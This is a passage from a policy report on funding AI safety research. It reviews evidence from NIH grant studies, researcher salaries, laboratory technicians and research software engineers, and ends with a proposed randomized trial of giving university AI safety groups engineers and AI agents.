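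- Does a company's money change what researchers find or report? The smaller the effect, the less reason there is to pay for research outside companies, or to worry about auditors whom developers choose.
- Do open papers, code and tools speed up other people's research? If they make little difference, a government institute that keeps its results secret or an X-Lab that sells them gives up less than supporters of open research think.
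- Can university researchers get models and computers good enough for the questions that matter? Where they can't, the work will have to happen in companies or in institutes with special access.
- Does public funding last long enough to keep a skilled team together? A university engineer and a civil servant at the AI Security Institute could both lose their jobs after one bad budget, while an auditor's income depends on a law that a legislature could repeal.

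## Whether new public money produces new research

Public grants for AI safety research are too new for anyone to know how much research they have added. Medicine has a much longer record. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds applications roughly in order of rank, so economists can compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out. Their results suggest that public money produces extra research, though less than the budget implies, and that much of this research happens outside the laboratories that won the grants.

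### Two studies of the same funder

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for standard NIH research grants from 1980 to 2000, including unsuccessful ones. They compared scientists just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase on the roughly 14 papers these scientists would have published without it.

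On this evidence, NIH paid $1.7 million for each additional paper. But Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists who narrowly miss one grant usually find another. A good laboratory that NIH turns down can apply to a foundation, or to NIH again the following year.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, studied research areas instead of individual scientists. They tested whether areas that got more NIH money later produced more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. NIH and the companies might both put money into an area that had just become promising, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers needed differences in funding that were due to luck.

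At the NIH, committees organised by scientific topic rank grant applications, but institutes organised by disease fund them. Each institute has to follow the committees' rankings in order, so an application ranked fifth among strong applications gets about the same priority as one ranked fifth among weak ones. Near the cutoff, a research area can therefore win or lose money for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its proposals.

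Azoulay and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. The National Cancer Institute has ten applications near its funding cutoff, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology. Each asks for $2 million, and the two groups have the same average scores. If chance decided which half to fund, each area would receive $5 million on average. Instead, tumour physiology gets three grants and cell signalling gets two, so tumour physiology has a windfall of $1 million and cell signalling is $1 million short.

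The actual calculation covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and company patents up to 2012. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 additional company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The 95% range runs from roughly zero to 5.3, so the windfalls alone don't quite rule out zero effect. A second method, which compared areas over time without relying on windfalls, gave a much more precise estimate of 3.2 patents, but it is more open to the objection that NIH and companies were following the same scientific news.

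Azoulay and colleagues also tested for crowding out, in which public money replaces private money. They counted all company patents in a research area, including those that didn't cite NIH-funded work. This total rose with NIH funding, by at least as much as the number of patents that cited NIH-funded work. It wouldn't have changed if NIH had only paid for research that companies were going to do anyway. The researchers also found no signs that companies had cut their investment in other areas.

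This is good evidence against complete crowding out, but it measures companies' patents rather than their research spending. A company could have cut its research budget and still patented more, for instance by hiring people trained on NIH grants.

### Why a small effect and a large one can both be right

Suppose three equally good laboratories need money, and a foundation can afford to support one of them. NIH then offers a single grant. Laboratory A wins it, B narrowly loses but gets the foundation's money, and C gets nothing. Someone who compares A with B sees two busy laboratories and concludes that the NIH grant made no difference. But without the grant, only one of the three would have had money, so the grant added a whole laboratory's work that the comparison missed.

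A study of the whole research area would capture the second laboratory's work if the foundation spent its money in that area. It would also capture uses of the research that the scientists never planned. Azoulay and colleagues found that over half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

The sizes of the two results point the same way. Ten million dollars pays for about six grants of the kind Jacob and Lefgren studied, and so for about six extra papers by the winners. Six papers would be a thin basis for 2.7 patents, when the average patent in Azoulay and colleagues' data cites 14 publications. Either those papers were unusually useful, or the money did a lot that a count of the winners' papers leaves out. (The two studies use different years and prices, so this is only a rough check.)

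Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for effects across the whole economy. They examined the significant postwar changes in the research budgets of five large American agencies and found that increases in non-defence research raised business productivity in the long run, with implied returns of 140% to 210%. This makes it unlikely that public research money as a whole merely replaces private money. But the estimate is an average over decades of physics, medicine and space research, so it doesn't show whether the next £10 million for AI alignment will add anything.

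Whether public money produces new AI safety research depends heavily on who else would have paid for it. A well-known alignment group in Oxford or Berkeley that loses a government grant competition may get the money from Coefficient Giving instead. If the group wins, Coefficient Giving can support somebody else, so the public grant still adds research as long as Coefficient Giving keeps spending on AI safety. If a frontier AI company would otherwise have paid, it might spend the savings on products. A grant probably makes the most direct difference to a capable group that no donor has heard of.

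The effects of research grants can take years to appear. Within ten years, only 20% of the NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 1985 had led to research that a patent cited. AI research moves faster than drug development, but a government that evaluated its AI safety grants after two years could still easily miss most of their effect. Few safety results will ever become patents, so a better measure would be the safety tests or training methods that companies adopted because of published research.

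### When the money becomes higher pay

Most research spending goes to salaries, and it takes years to train a researcher. If a government suddenly spends more, universities and companies compete for largely the same people, and some of the new money goes to raises. Using American survey data, Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that government research spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' pay, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Estimates that ignore these raises may overstate the effect of research policy by 30% to 50%.

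His range of 30% to 50% gives a rough estimate of what a 10% budget increase buys. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, half of them publicly funded and half in companies, who cost £100,000 each, for a total of £100 million. If pay stays the same, another £10 million from the government buys 100 more researchers. If that figure is 30% too high, the true number is 100 ÷ 1.3, or about 77. If it's 50% too high, the number is about 67. The rest of the money goes to raising pay across the field by 2% to 3%.

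| | Pay doesn't change | Usual estimate 30% too high | Usual estimate 50% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each researcher | £100,000 | £102,100 | £103,100 |
| Publicly funded researchers (500 before) | 600 | 587 | 582 |
| Company researchers (500 before) | 500 | 490 | 485 |
| Researchers added | 100 | 77 | 67 |

A 10% increase in the budget buys about 7% to 8% more research. Between a fifth and a third of the new money goes to a pay rise of 2% or 3% for everyone in the field, including the 1,000 people who were already there.

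The table also shows why counting publicly funded posts is misleading. The government funds 82 to 87 new ones, but companies with fixed budgets lose 10 to 15. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers that get no federal money but have to pay their scientists more because the government is hiring electrical engineers.

These figures assume that the extra research is proportional to the number of researchers and that all spending is on people. They also apply only to the first few years. Higher pay should eventually persuade more students to enter the field, and then the same budget will buy more research.

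### Is the problem worse in AI?

An extra £27 million for British universities is much too small to change what a machine learning engineer earns in London. Companies set salaries in AI, and frontier companies can outbid any university for the same people. Goolsbee found that government research spending raised salaries most where the government was a major employer. Mining, civil and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, didn't get the raises.

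The problem for universities is instead that engineers' pay is already high. If they matched the AI Security Institute's pay, universities could hire about a quarter fewer engineers on a fixed budget. That is about the same proportion as in Goolsbee's research, even though the universities' hiring wouldn't have raised anyone else's pay.

The exception is the small number of people who already have several years' experience in AI safety. If a government tried to hire 100 of them at once, it would be seeking the equivalent of more than a quarter of the 373 full-time safety staff whom Glass.ai counted at four frontier companies. Most of the new university posts would go to people already doing safety research elsewhere. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for a university can publish more freely and criticise Anthropic's models, which may be worth paying for. But the total amount of safety research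 would hardly change, and might fall if she no longer had access to the newest models.

A funder can avoid much of this by increasing the budget gradually and hiring from the far larger group of people who work on machine learning but not on safety. It can also fund the training of new researchers. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2001) criticised American policy for subsidising companies' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more of them. *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists* (2025), a set of conference slides, also distinguishes the demand for scientists from their supply, and suggests that paying for education may be the most direct way to get more innovation.

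### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Hiring from neighbouring fields only works if established researchers are willing to change what they study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured this willingness with NIH data. Besides its open competitions, NIH issues targeted calls for research on a particular disease, method or group of patients. Myers looked at which scientists responded to these calls, how much money each call offered and how close it was to the scientist's earlier work.

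Similarity to scientists' existing work mattered far more than money. Scientists were much more likely to apply if the call was close to what they already did, according to the American Economic Association. In an early version of the paper, getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Myers described a difference of that size as qualitatively small. The published abstract gives no such figure, only that a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The general finding is therefore safer to rely on than the $1 million figure.

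Scientists consider their chance of winning a grant as well as its size. The Alignment Project gave out £27 million in response to more than 800 applications, so an application was worth about £34,000 on average. That is a weak reason for a professor with a successful laboratory to start again in an unfamiliar field.

Computer scientists may find it easier to switch topics than biologists, who might need to breed a new strain of mice. Someone who studies why image classifiers fail can use many of the same tools to study why chatbots fail. Nobody has repeated Myers's measurements for AI, so it isn't clear how much less switching would cost.

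Some of the Alignment Project's awards fit his finding well. The economists Bergemann and Morris still work on incentives, and Silverstein still works on optimisers.

Recruiting researchers whose work is already close to AI safety is sensible and costs the least, but some of them would have done much the same research without the grant. A specialist in robust machine learning may need to rewrite only the introduction to her proposal, leaving the research unchanged. A biologist or a cryptographer would bring something new, but would need much more money and time. A funder could offer small grants to researchers in closely related fields and a few large, long ones to those in more distant fields, and judge the two groups by different standards.

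Myers estimated that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra expense. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. But both effects faded after four to five years, according to LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). If AI researchers behave the same way, a single grant of six to 24 months will draw a professor into AI safety only temporarily. Gaps between grants would make it even harder to keep her in the field.

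### Do the people it trains stay?

Students don't have an old research programme to give up, so training them avoids most of the switching cost. But they may leave for industry, as nearly 70% of new AI PhDs did in 2020, according to Klyman and colleagues. A British PhD student costs about £103,000 in stipend and fees over four years. If 70% of British students also left for industry, the public would pay about £344,000 for each one who didn't. That is close to the £364,000 needed for a senior engineer's pay and on-costs over five years.

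The comparison undervalues students, because they do research while they train, and some of those who join companies will work on safety there. It also ignores the professors who leave. When a professor moves to a company, the university may lose both a researcher and the supervisor of its next ten students, and it usually can't compete on salary with a company that pays three times as much.

Funders can keep people by requiring them to stay. The American CyberCorps scholarships pay for degrees in cybersecurity, and graduates must then work for the government, normally for as long as the scholarship lasted, or repay the money. A high placement rate is therefore partly a result of the contract. The better measure is how many graduates are still in public service several years after they are free to leave, compared with similar students who never had the scholarship. Students who sign up for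 such schemes probably already like the idea of government work.

The arrangement also depends on the government having jobs to offer. During the 2025 federal hiring freeze, graduates owed the government service when it had largely stopped hiring.

In July 2026, NSF announced the first awards under an expanded version, CyberAICorps. Colleges and universities will teach students to use AI for tasks such as detecting and investigating attacks, and to build AI systems that can withstand attack. Building such systems overlaps with AI safety research, but the scheme trains people to defend systems rather than to study whether a model deceives its users. Its first students haven't graduated, so it has no track record of its own.

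A similar scholarship for AI safety would soon run short of places for graduates to work. Neither CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute is big enough to take several hundred graduates a year. A government could let them serve in universities or nonprofits instead, which would also better suit the aim of open research, but it would then need to fund those posts as well as the degrees.

Canada has tried to attract researchers with good conditions rather than bind them by contract. Its national AI strategy, which began in 2017, funds research chairs at AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. CIFAR, which now also runs Canada's AI safety research programme, manages the chairs. Each one gives an established researcher several years of reliable funding, which addresses the main weakness of short grants.

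It is harder to tell how many chairholders would have left without the strategy. Bengio and Hinton had both worked in Canada for decades before 2017, so counting the famous researchers who are still there would exaggerate the strategy's effect. An evaluation would have to compare chairholders with researchers who had similar offers from abroad but no chair.

Researchers who stay in the country can still come to depend on AI companies. Hinton worked for Google for ten years while keeping his connection with the University of Toronto. DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in 2017 around professors from the University of Alberta, and closed it in 2023. A strong public research centre attracts companies, which then hire its researchers. This is a success for a government that wants an AI industry, but at best a mixed result for one that wants experts who don't depend on AI companies. A funder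 with the second aim should include limits on outside employment in the terms of the chairs it funds.

### What would settle the question for AI safety

The obvious test, following the Alignment Project's 60 winners and the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out, would include too few teams to detect an effect like the one Jacob and Lefgren found. If the number of papers that similar teams publish in five years typically varies by about ten either way, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about four papers to be distinguishable from chance, so an effect of one paper would go undetected.

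The cutoff method also doesn't fit many science funding systems, according to *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of an NIH programme for postdocs. The method assumes that a score decides who gets the money, but in many agencies officials also use their own judgement. If the Alignment Project's selection board drew lots among the proposals it found hardest to separate, later comparisons would be much fairer, at almost no cost.

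A simpler test would be to check, two or three years later, how many of the 41 unfunded proposals went ahead anyway and who paid for them. If 30 did, most of the public money probably went to research that would have found another sponsor, whereas if only five did, the case for public funding would be much stronger. The AI Security Institute already has the proposals and the applicants' contact details, so this would take one researcher a few months.

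The same survey could record how many people each team hired, funded or not, and where they had worked before. If most of the recruits came from other AI safety organisations, the grants mainly moved researchers between employers. Comparing each team leader's publications before and after the grant would show whether it changed what they researched or only how they described it.

Retention takes longer to measure. Funders would need to record where students and engineers work one, three and five years after a grant ends, and whether they still do safety research that they can publish. Funders could make a short annual survey a condition of the grant, as long as they also paid for someone to follow up with people who don't reply.

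## Whether support staff raise research output

A British professor can take on almost three PhD students for the price of one senior engineer. The case for paying support staff depends partly on whether the engineer would add more research than the students, which very few people have tried to measure. The best evidence comes from biology laboratories, where experienced researchers appear to add more than students, but the results for technicians are mixed.

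### Staff lists from MIT

Many technicians are never listed as authors of the papers they help to produce, so counting authors leaves them out. In *Bringing the lab back in* (2015), Annamaria Conti and Christopher Liu instead used complete staff lists from MIT's biology department for 1966 to 2000, which cover 119 professors and 5,694 other laboratory members. They examined how changes in the number of students, postdocs and technicians related to each laboratory's papers.

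According to Howie's *Who to Hire?*, an article for the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, each additional laboratory member was associated with an extra quarter of a paper a year. The average laboratory had about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians. An extra postdoc was associated with 0.31 more papers and an extra student with 0.14 more, while an extra technician was associated with no change. The gains shrank as laboratories grew, and above 25 people each new member was associated with fewer papers.

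The results change for papers in the most prestigious journals. About 15% of the department's 7,844 papers appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, and Conti and Liu counted these as breakthroughs. Technicians contributed to them about as much as students did, and about as much as postdocs who had won their own fellowships. Postdocs without fellowships had no visible effect.

Any effect of technicians on the best papers may not show up in the total because those papers are a small share of it. Each laboratory published about 5.3 papers a year, of which only about 0.8 were in the three journals. Even a fairly large effect on the smaller number could be hidden by year-to-year variation in the total.

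The other explanation is that ambitious projects require more technicians. A laboratory that spends three years breeding mice for one ambitious paper needs technicians to look after the mice and publishes little in the meantime, while a laboratory that produces short papers needs fewer technicians. Employing technicians would then be correlated with breakthroughs but not with total output, even if hiring one had no effect on what a laboratory could do.

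The main problem with estimates of this kind is that productive laboratories can afford more staff. A professor who makes a famous discovery wins more grants and hires more people, so the staff may be a result of the success. This bias should make every kind of staff look more useful than they are. Technicians show no link to total output even so, which is a real difficulty for advocates of support staff.

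The figures for postdocs show how selection can distort the comparison. Postdocs with fellowships went with 0.29 extra papers a year, compared with 0.19 for those with grant support. But funders give fellowships to promising people, who then choose good laboratories. (Both figures are below the 0.31 for postdocs in general, so they presumably come from a separate calculation.)

Combining the MIT estimates with British salaries suggests that a senior engineer at £72,700 would have to add roughly 0.4 papers a year to match students and postdocs on cost per paper. Those papers could be written by anyone in the group. A student costs about £25,800 a year before overhead and adds 0.14 papers, so each extra paper would cost about £184,000. A postdoc costs about £55,800 before overhead and adds 0.31 papers, or about £180,000 per extra paper.

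At the postdocs' rate, 0.4 papers takes about 15 months of work, so the engineer would have to save each of five postdocs about three months a year. That is plausible in a group that depends heavily on its own software. An engineer the group uses only one day a week probably couldn't save that much time. But the calculation leaves out the value of the training students receive.

### British laboratories on a single day

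In *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) asked the heads of British biology laboratories how many people worked for them, then counted the papers each head had published over the previous five years. They wrote to 2,849 people, and their final sample was 398 laboratories. The average laboratory had 3.0 PhD students, 2.1 postdocs, 0.7 other researchers and 0.5 technicians, and its head had published 22 papers.

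Cook and colleagues found that laboratories with more students, postdocs or other researchers had published more papers. The link was strongest for postdocs, though the difference between postdocs and students narrowly missed statistical significance. They found no significant link for technicians. Only the number of postdocs was related to how often other scientists cited the papers.

These results agree with the MIT ones on total output, but the British data are weaker evidence about causes. Cook and colleagues counted staff on a single day but papers over the preceding years. A postdoc who had just arrived couldn't have helped with a paper from three years earlier, but that paper may well have helped the professor win the money to hire her. The effect of technicians is also hard to measure in this sample, because the average laboratory has only half a technician and many laboratories may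 rely on technicians who work for the whole department.

Cook and colleagues concluded instead that a funder who wants more papers should pay for more professors with small groups, unless a student or postdoc costs less than a fifth as much as a professor. Their simple straight-line estimate was that a professor working alone would publish about ten papers in five years, and each extra group member would add about two.

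If governments followed that advice in AI safety, the shortage of engineers could get worse, because small groups are the least able to keep an engineer busy.

### Following the money through American laboratories

Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, used payroll records from 72 American university campuses to identify who worked on NIH-funded projects, then matched the names to a database of biomedical papers. Their data cover 10,202 laboratories, which on average received about $362,000 a year from NIH and had nine people on the payroll. Most of these people charged only part of their time to the grants, so the nine equalled about two full-time posts.

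When a laboratory's funding rose by $100,000, three-quarters of the extra direct spending went on people. Employment of faculty and research staff rose most, but the "other staff" category, which includes technical support, rose faster in percentage terms. Larger laboratories therefore had a higher share of faculty and staff. This is some evidence that professors want support staff when they can afford them, but it doesn't prove that the staff make the laboratory more productive.

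Sattari and colleagues compared each laboratory with itself at different times to separate cause from effect. For example, if a laboratory gets an extra $100,000 in 2015 and the money causes it to publish more, the additional papers should appear from 2016 onwards. If the laboratory was already publishing more in 2013 and 2014, its success may have attracted the money.

When Sattari and colleagues compared different laboratories with each other, the number of papers was strongly related to later funding and only weakly to earlier funding, meaning that success brought in money. Most of this pattern disappeared when they compared each laboratory only with itself over time, and an extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers over the next three years. More than half of the increase came in the third year.

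Of the 0.8 papers per $100,000, only about 0.12 acknowledged the grant. The rest were other papers by people who had worked on it, sometimes after they had left. This may explain part of the gap between Sattari and colleagues' result and the much smaller effect that Jacob and Lefgren found when they followed individual applicants. At these rates, a $1.7 million grant would lead to nearly 14 papers, but only about two would acknowledge it, which is close to Jacob and Lefgren's estimate of one.

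The table shows the increase by job. Sattari and colleagues give the increases for staff and students as percentages, and the numbers of papers are calculated from those percentages.

| Authors | Papers per laboratory per year | Increase per extra $100,000 | Extra papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 20.1 | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| Research staff | 4.2 | about 3–4% | 0.13–0.17 |
| Graduate students | 2.1 | about 3–4% | 0.06–0.08 |
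| Other staff | 0.8 | about 3–4% | 0.02–0.03 |

After the laboratory's funding rose, the increase in papers was about twice as large for research staff as for graduate students. This doesn't measure how much each staff scientist contributes relative to a student, because a paper by a professor, a student and an engineer counts once in each of their rows, and the laboratory may have used the extra money to hire more staff than students. A funder also needs to know what would happen if the laboratory received the same money with instructions to hire an engineer, and the table doesn't show that.

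The estimates for each type of job are imprecise, and for some jobs the number of papers began to rise before the money arrived. Postdocs published more in the year before a grant, perhaps because professors had already started hiring. Sattari and colleagues warn that richer laboratories may attract more able recruits, and that NIH may be good at spotting laboratories about to do well. Either would make the money look more effective than it was.

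Students' papers also take longer to appear. About 60% of the graduate students' papers in the data came out after the laboratory had stopped paying them. A comparison of an engineer with three students over a three-year grant would therefore omit much of the students' later work. It would also omit the value of any software the engineer left behind, which no count of the engineer's own papers would capture.

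Most of the overall effect came from large, research-heavy universities, and experienced professors seemed to benefit more from extra money than new professors did. This is a reason for caution in applying the findings to AI safety, where many groups are small and new. These groups may benefit most from an engineer because they have none, or they may lack enough steady project work to keep one busy.

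*Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) examines prominent scientists' papers and co-authors, and finds that productivity is more likely to attract collaborators than collaborators are to raise productivity. The pattern is clearest in fields organised around laboratories. Co-authors aren't employees, but successful professors probably attract both, which is another reason to be cautious about concluding that support staff raise output.

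None of these datasets includes university AI research engineers as a separate group. A technician who prepared samples in 1975 had a very different job from an engineer who runs experiments on a hundred GPUs. The results for postdocs may be a better guide to staff scientists, who also have research training and several years' experience. The postdoc results suggest that experience is worth paying for, but the MIT costs work out about the same for postdocs and students.

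### Research software engineers in Britain

Universities employed programmers long before they had a name for the job. Many were officially postdocs or research assistants, so their employers judged them on papers they had little time to write. In 2012, people at a workshop run by the Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that promotes better research software, began calling the role "research software engineer". Baxter and four colleagues used the name as the title of a paper at a conference in Oxford that year. *Seeking Enlightenment* (2024) cites that paper and describes one such team's attempt to base its working methods on evidence.

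University College London set up a central group of software engineers in 2012, and many other British universities have since done the same. In 2015 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of the main public funders of British science, invited engineers to apply for fellowships in their own names. Fellows could choose a programme of work and build a team, much as a young professor would, without having to present software as secondary to their papers.

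The growth of these groups is better evidence than an engineer's own account of her usefulness. Professors who pay for an engineer's time have less left for students and travel, so those who keep booking engineers presumably think the help is worth the price. This inference is weaker when a funder has set the money aside for software. Professors may also be wrong about the value of the help, and bookings don't show how much research would have happened without it.

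Surveys also don't show whether another engineer would add more to research output than another postdoc who can program. When the Software Sustainability Institute surveyed researchers at leading British universities in 2014, most said their work would be impractical without research software. Their answers show how much they depend on software in general, including spreadsheets and commercial packages.

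Thompson and Chapin write that the benefits of senior staff are "especially well established" in fields that depend on software. They cite the history of deep learning and a National Science Foundation statement that software is "directly responsible for increased scientific productivity". The foundation's statement is about software rather than the people who maintain it. Thompson and Chapin also report that professors in the geosciences are "desperate" for money to hire engineers, based on the experience of one of them. That may well be true, but professors are short of money for most things, so it is weak evidence that engineers raise research output.

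Measuring the effect would require comparing similar projects with and without an engineer. University groups could do this with records they already have. They often can't serve every project at once, so some professors get an engineer in March and others wait until September. If chance mostly decides who waits, the difference in output between the two sets of projects over the summer would be a fair estimate of what the engineer added.

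### An award in the staff scientist's name

The US National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, offers the Research Specialist Award (R50) to people who do research without running a laboratory. It is the closest thing to an existing test of attaching the money to the scientist instead of the professor.

The National Cancer Institute's *NCI R50 Research Specialist Award* covers part or all of a scientist's salary for up to five years, plus annual travel money for conferences and training. The scientist must spend at least six months of each year on institute-funded work, according to GrantExec's *NCI Research Specialist (Laboratory-based Scientist) Award (R50 Clinical Trial Not Allowed)*. The award doesn't pay for equipment, students or the scientist's own research budget, so the scientist still depends on a laboratory or shared facility with its own funding.

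The award has had separate versions for scientists in laboratories, for those in shared facilities and, under NIH's *PAR-24-274*, for doctors who support clinical trials. An applicant from a shared facility must be in a post that doesn't lead to tenure and must not have held or applied for an independent NIH grant in the past five years. This rule keeps the award from becoming a fallback for people who narrowly failed to become professors. Reviewers consider the applicant's achievements, the role's importance to the facility and whether the institution is a suitable place to continue the work.

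The institute has put the number of award holders at over 50, which is small for a funder of cancer research across the whole United States. Even so, NIH has reissued the call several times, and in May 2026 it was planning a version that combined laboratories and shared facilities, according to AI Analytics' *NCI Research Specialist Award for Core and Laboratory-based Scientists* (2026). The institute evidently thinks the award is worth keeping, but a forecast call does not guarantee funding.

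Holders of the National Cancer Institute's R50 award describe the benefits that advocates of support staff would predict. On the institute's *NCI Research Specialist Award (R50)* page, Elizabeth Bartom of Northwestern University explains that researchers often want a quick answer to one question and are less interested in general solutions. The award gave her the independence to spend time on reusable computing tools. Laura Pascal of the University of Pittsburgh told the institute that she worried less about job stability and writing grants, and had more time for research and training others.

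Bartom's account is particularly relevant to AI safety, where a student may write a scoring program for one paper and then discard it. But these accounts come from award winners and appear on a website that promotes the award. Someone whose award made no difference would be unlikely to appear there.

When the R50 award was new, the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology (ASBMB) welcomed it and endorsed relying more on staff scientists. It also wrote that it knew of no "rigorous, data-driven, systematic assessment" of different ways to staff a laboratory. The later descriptions of the R50 include achievements and testimonials, but no comparison between winners and similar scientists who did not win.

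Such a comparison would have to follow the laboratories as well as the scientists. Suppose a professor already pays a staff scientist from a project grant. If the scientist wins an R50, the professor can spend the saved salary on a postdoc. The award then adds the postdoc's research, while the scientist's own work may hardly change. If the scientist does not win and the professor keeps paying her, a count of her papers would show no effect from the award.

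The R50 has probably made some staff scientists' jobs more secure and more attractive. Whether it has produced more cancer research is unknown.

### Technicians' careers

British efforts to improve technicians' careers have been broader and have focused on employers rather than individual awards. In 2017 a group of universities and research institutes launched the Technician Commitment, with support from the Science Council and the Gatsby Foundation, according to HESA's *What do we know about technicians?*. Employers that join promise to give technicians more recognition and better career prospects.

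The Technician Commitment's *Inception to Impact*, its own review after seven years, reports that more employers accept professional registration in place of traditional qualifications, and that many pay for registration. It also credits the initiative with helping win "many millions of pounds" for technicians. Some of that money, from the public funder Research England, set up the UK Institute for Technical Skills and Strategy, which now runs the initiative. These are worthwhile changes for technicians, but the review doesn't measure how much research they support.

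Wragg, Harris and colleagues surveyed 1,766 technical staff in Britain and held focus groups with 44 of them. They found that many now teach students, which has blurred the line between technical and academic jobs. A university that counts only papers would therefore undervalue its technicians. An engineer hired for research may also spend much of her time teaching students to program, which could be a good use of her time in an AI safety group whose students all write their own code.

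The Productivity Institute's *The role of universities in supporting technical pathways* suggests that technical staff could become around 10% more productive, which would be worth more than £100 million to the economy. This is a projection rather than a measured effect. If a 10% gain is worth roughly £100 million, technical staff now produce about £1 billion a year, and a 2% gain would be worth about £20 million.

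Technicians and their colleagues have long argued that laboratories can't function without technicians. McLaren and Dent, in *Simple steps to capture contributions would bring wide benefits*, cite a 2004 report's rule of thumb that a skilled technician is someone whose absence brings research to a halt. The Royal Society (2025) calls technicians, engineers and specialists "the backbone of any lab" and complains that outsiders rarely notice them.

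These claims can be true even if Conti and Liu are right that another technician adds nothing to a laboratory's total output. If ten scientists use a microscope that only one person can repair, their research stops without her, but a second person with the same skills would be idle most of the day. The average MIT laboratory already had two technicians. A university AI safety group with no engineer could gain far more from its first one than those laboratories gained from another technician.

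The British laboratories that Cook and colleagues studied count against this argument, because they averaged only half a technician each and still showed no benefit from having more. Technicians shared across the department might have met the laboratories' basic needs. Few AI safety groups have similar shared staff, except at universities with a central pool of engineers.

### Whether AI agents can replace support staff

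All of this evidence predates AI agents that can write most of a research project's code. A government that funds an engineer for five years has to guess how much of the job will still need a person by the end.

One early test is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

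In these two cases, the agents managed the work that professors hire engineers to do, but fell short in judging whether an experiment answers the question. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and newer models have come out since. If the pattern holds, though, a group may need fewer people who mainly write code and more who know the research well enough to reject a plausible but wrong result. An experienced staff scientist might then be a better investment than a programmer.

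People who expect AI agents to replace engineers can point out that much of the work is routine. For example, an agent may be able to repair a testing program overnight after a company changes how outside software connects to its model. A professor who can't afford an engineer might not need one if she has good agents.

The opposite view is that people who can check and maintain code become more valuable as code becomes easier to produce. If the agent's repair slightly changes how the program scores answers, a new model may appear safer than the old one even though its behaviour has not improved, and somebody has to notice the change in scoring. A group that produces five times as much software also has proportionally more code to understand when something goes wrong.

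The effect of AI agents on support engineers depends on how many experiments a group has to run and how hard the agents' work is to check. Suppose an experiment takes an engineer eight days to program and two to check. In a year of 220 working days, she can complete 22. If agents reduce the programming to one day of writing instructions and checking still takes two, she can complete 73.

A group with enough ideas and computing power for 73 experiments now gets more than three times as much output from its engineer, but one that can use only 22 needs her for 66 days, less than a third of a post. If the agents' mistakes are subtle and checking each experiment takes six days instead of two, she can complete only 31 and the gain is modest.

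This strengthens the case for a central pool over a dedicated engineer in each group, and it makes a narrow job description risky. If a funder pays someone to "write research code", agents may do this well in two years, while the same person could spend those years checking results, looking after data and teaching students.

Unlike cancer researchers, AI safety researchers want to test the products of the same companies whose models the best agents run on. A company could withdraw access or change the model mid-study. The agents might also make mistakes that favour their maker's systems, even if nobody intended it. Researchers could use an open-weight model on a public computer instead, but it would be less capable. An engineer employed by the university gives them more reliable independent support, provided she can still understand the code without a company's agent to explain it.

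### A trial that would settle it

A funder could answer much of this question with a randomized trial. It would invite university AI safety groups that want an engineer and could supervise one, then randomly give half of them an engineer and the other half the same amount of money for students or postdocs. Half of the groups in each arm, also chosen at random, would get generous access to AI agents. Productive groups would be no more likely than weak ones to get an engineer, which removes the main problem with the existing studies.

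The number of papers published would be a poor main measure for a trial of support staff. To match what students or postdocs would produce for the same money, an engineer at £72,700 a year has to add about two papers over five years. But the number of papers British biology laboratories publish in that time has a standard deviation of about 19. If AI safety groups vary as much, a trial would need roughly 1,400 groups with an engineer and 1,400 without to have a good chance of detecting a difference of two papers. Even if the groups' past output explained half of the variation, the trial would need about 700 of each, which is far more university AI safety groups than exist.

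A more direct measure would be whether an outside programmer can rerun a group's main experiment a year after the funding ends, using only what the group has published. If the rerun succeeded for 40% of groups without an engineer and 70% of groups with one, comparing about 40 groups of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Employing 40 engineers for two years would cost £5.8 million before overhead, and the groups without engineers would receive the same amount. Reviewers who didn't know which groups had engineers could also check the results for errors.

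A trial with 80 research groups would show whether engineers help overall, but testing whether AI agents change that effect would take about four times as many. A central pool of engineers could run the larger test more cheaply. If it lent each of 20 engineers to a different project every three months, it would complete 320 placements in four years. The pool would choose at random which projects went first and compare them with the projects still waiting. Three months is long enough to test whether an engineer makes an experiment faster and more reliable, but not whether her software lasts for years.

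Projects with agents should gain little or nothing from also having an engineer if agents can replace engineers, but should gain the most if agents make skilled people more valuable. The funder should also record how the engineers spend their time, because a post that shifts from mostly programming in the first year to mostly checking by the fourth would need a different kind of recruit.

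## Whether the source of funding affects findings

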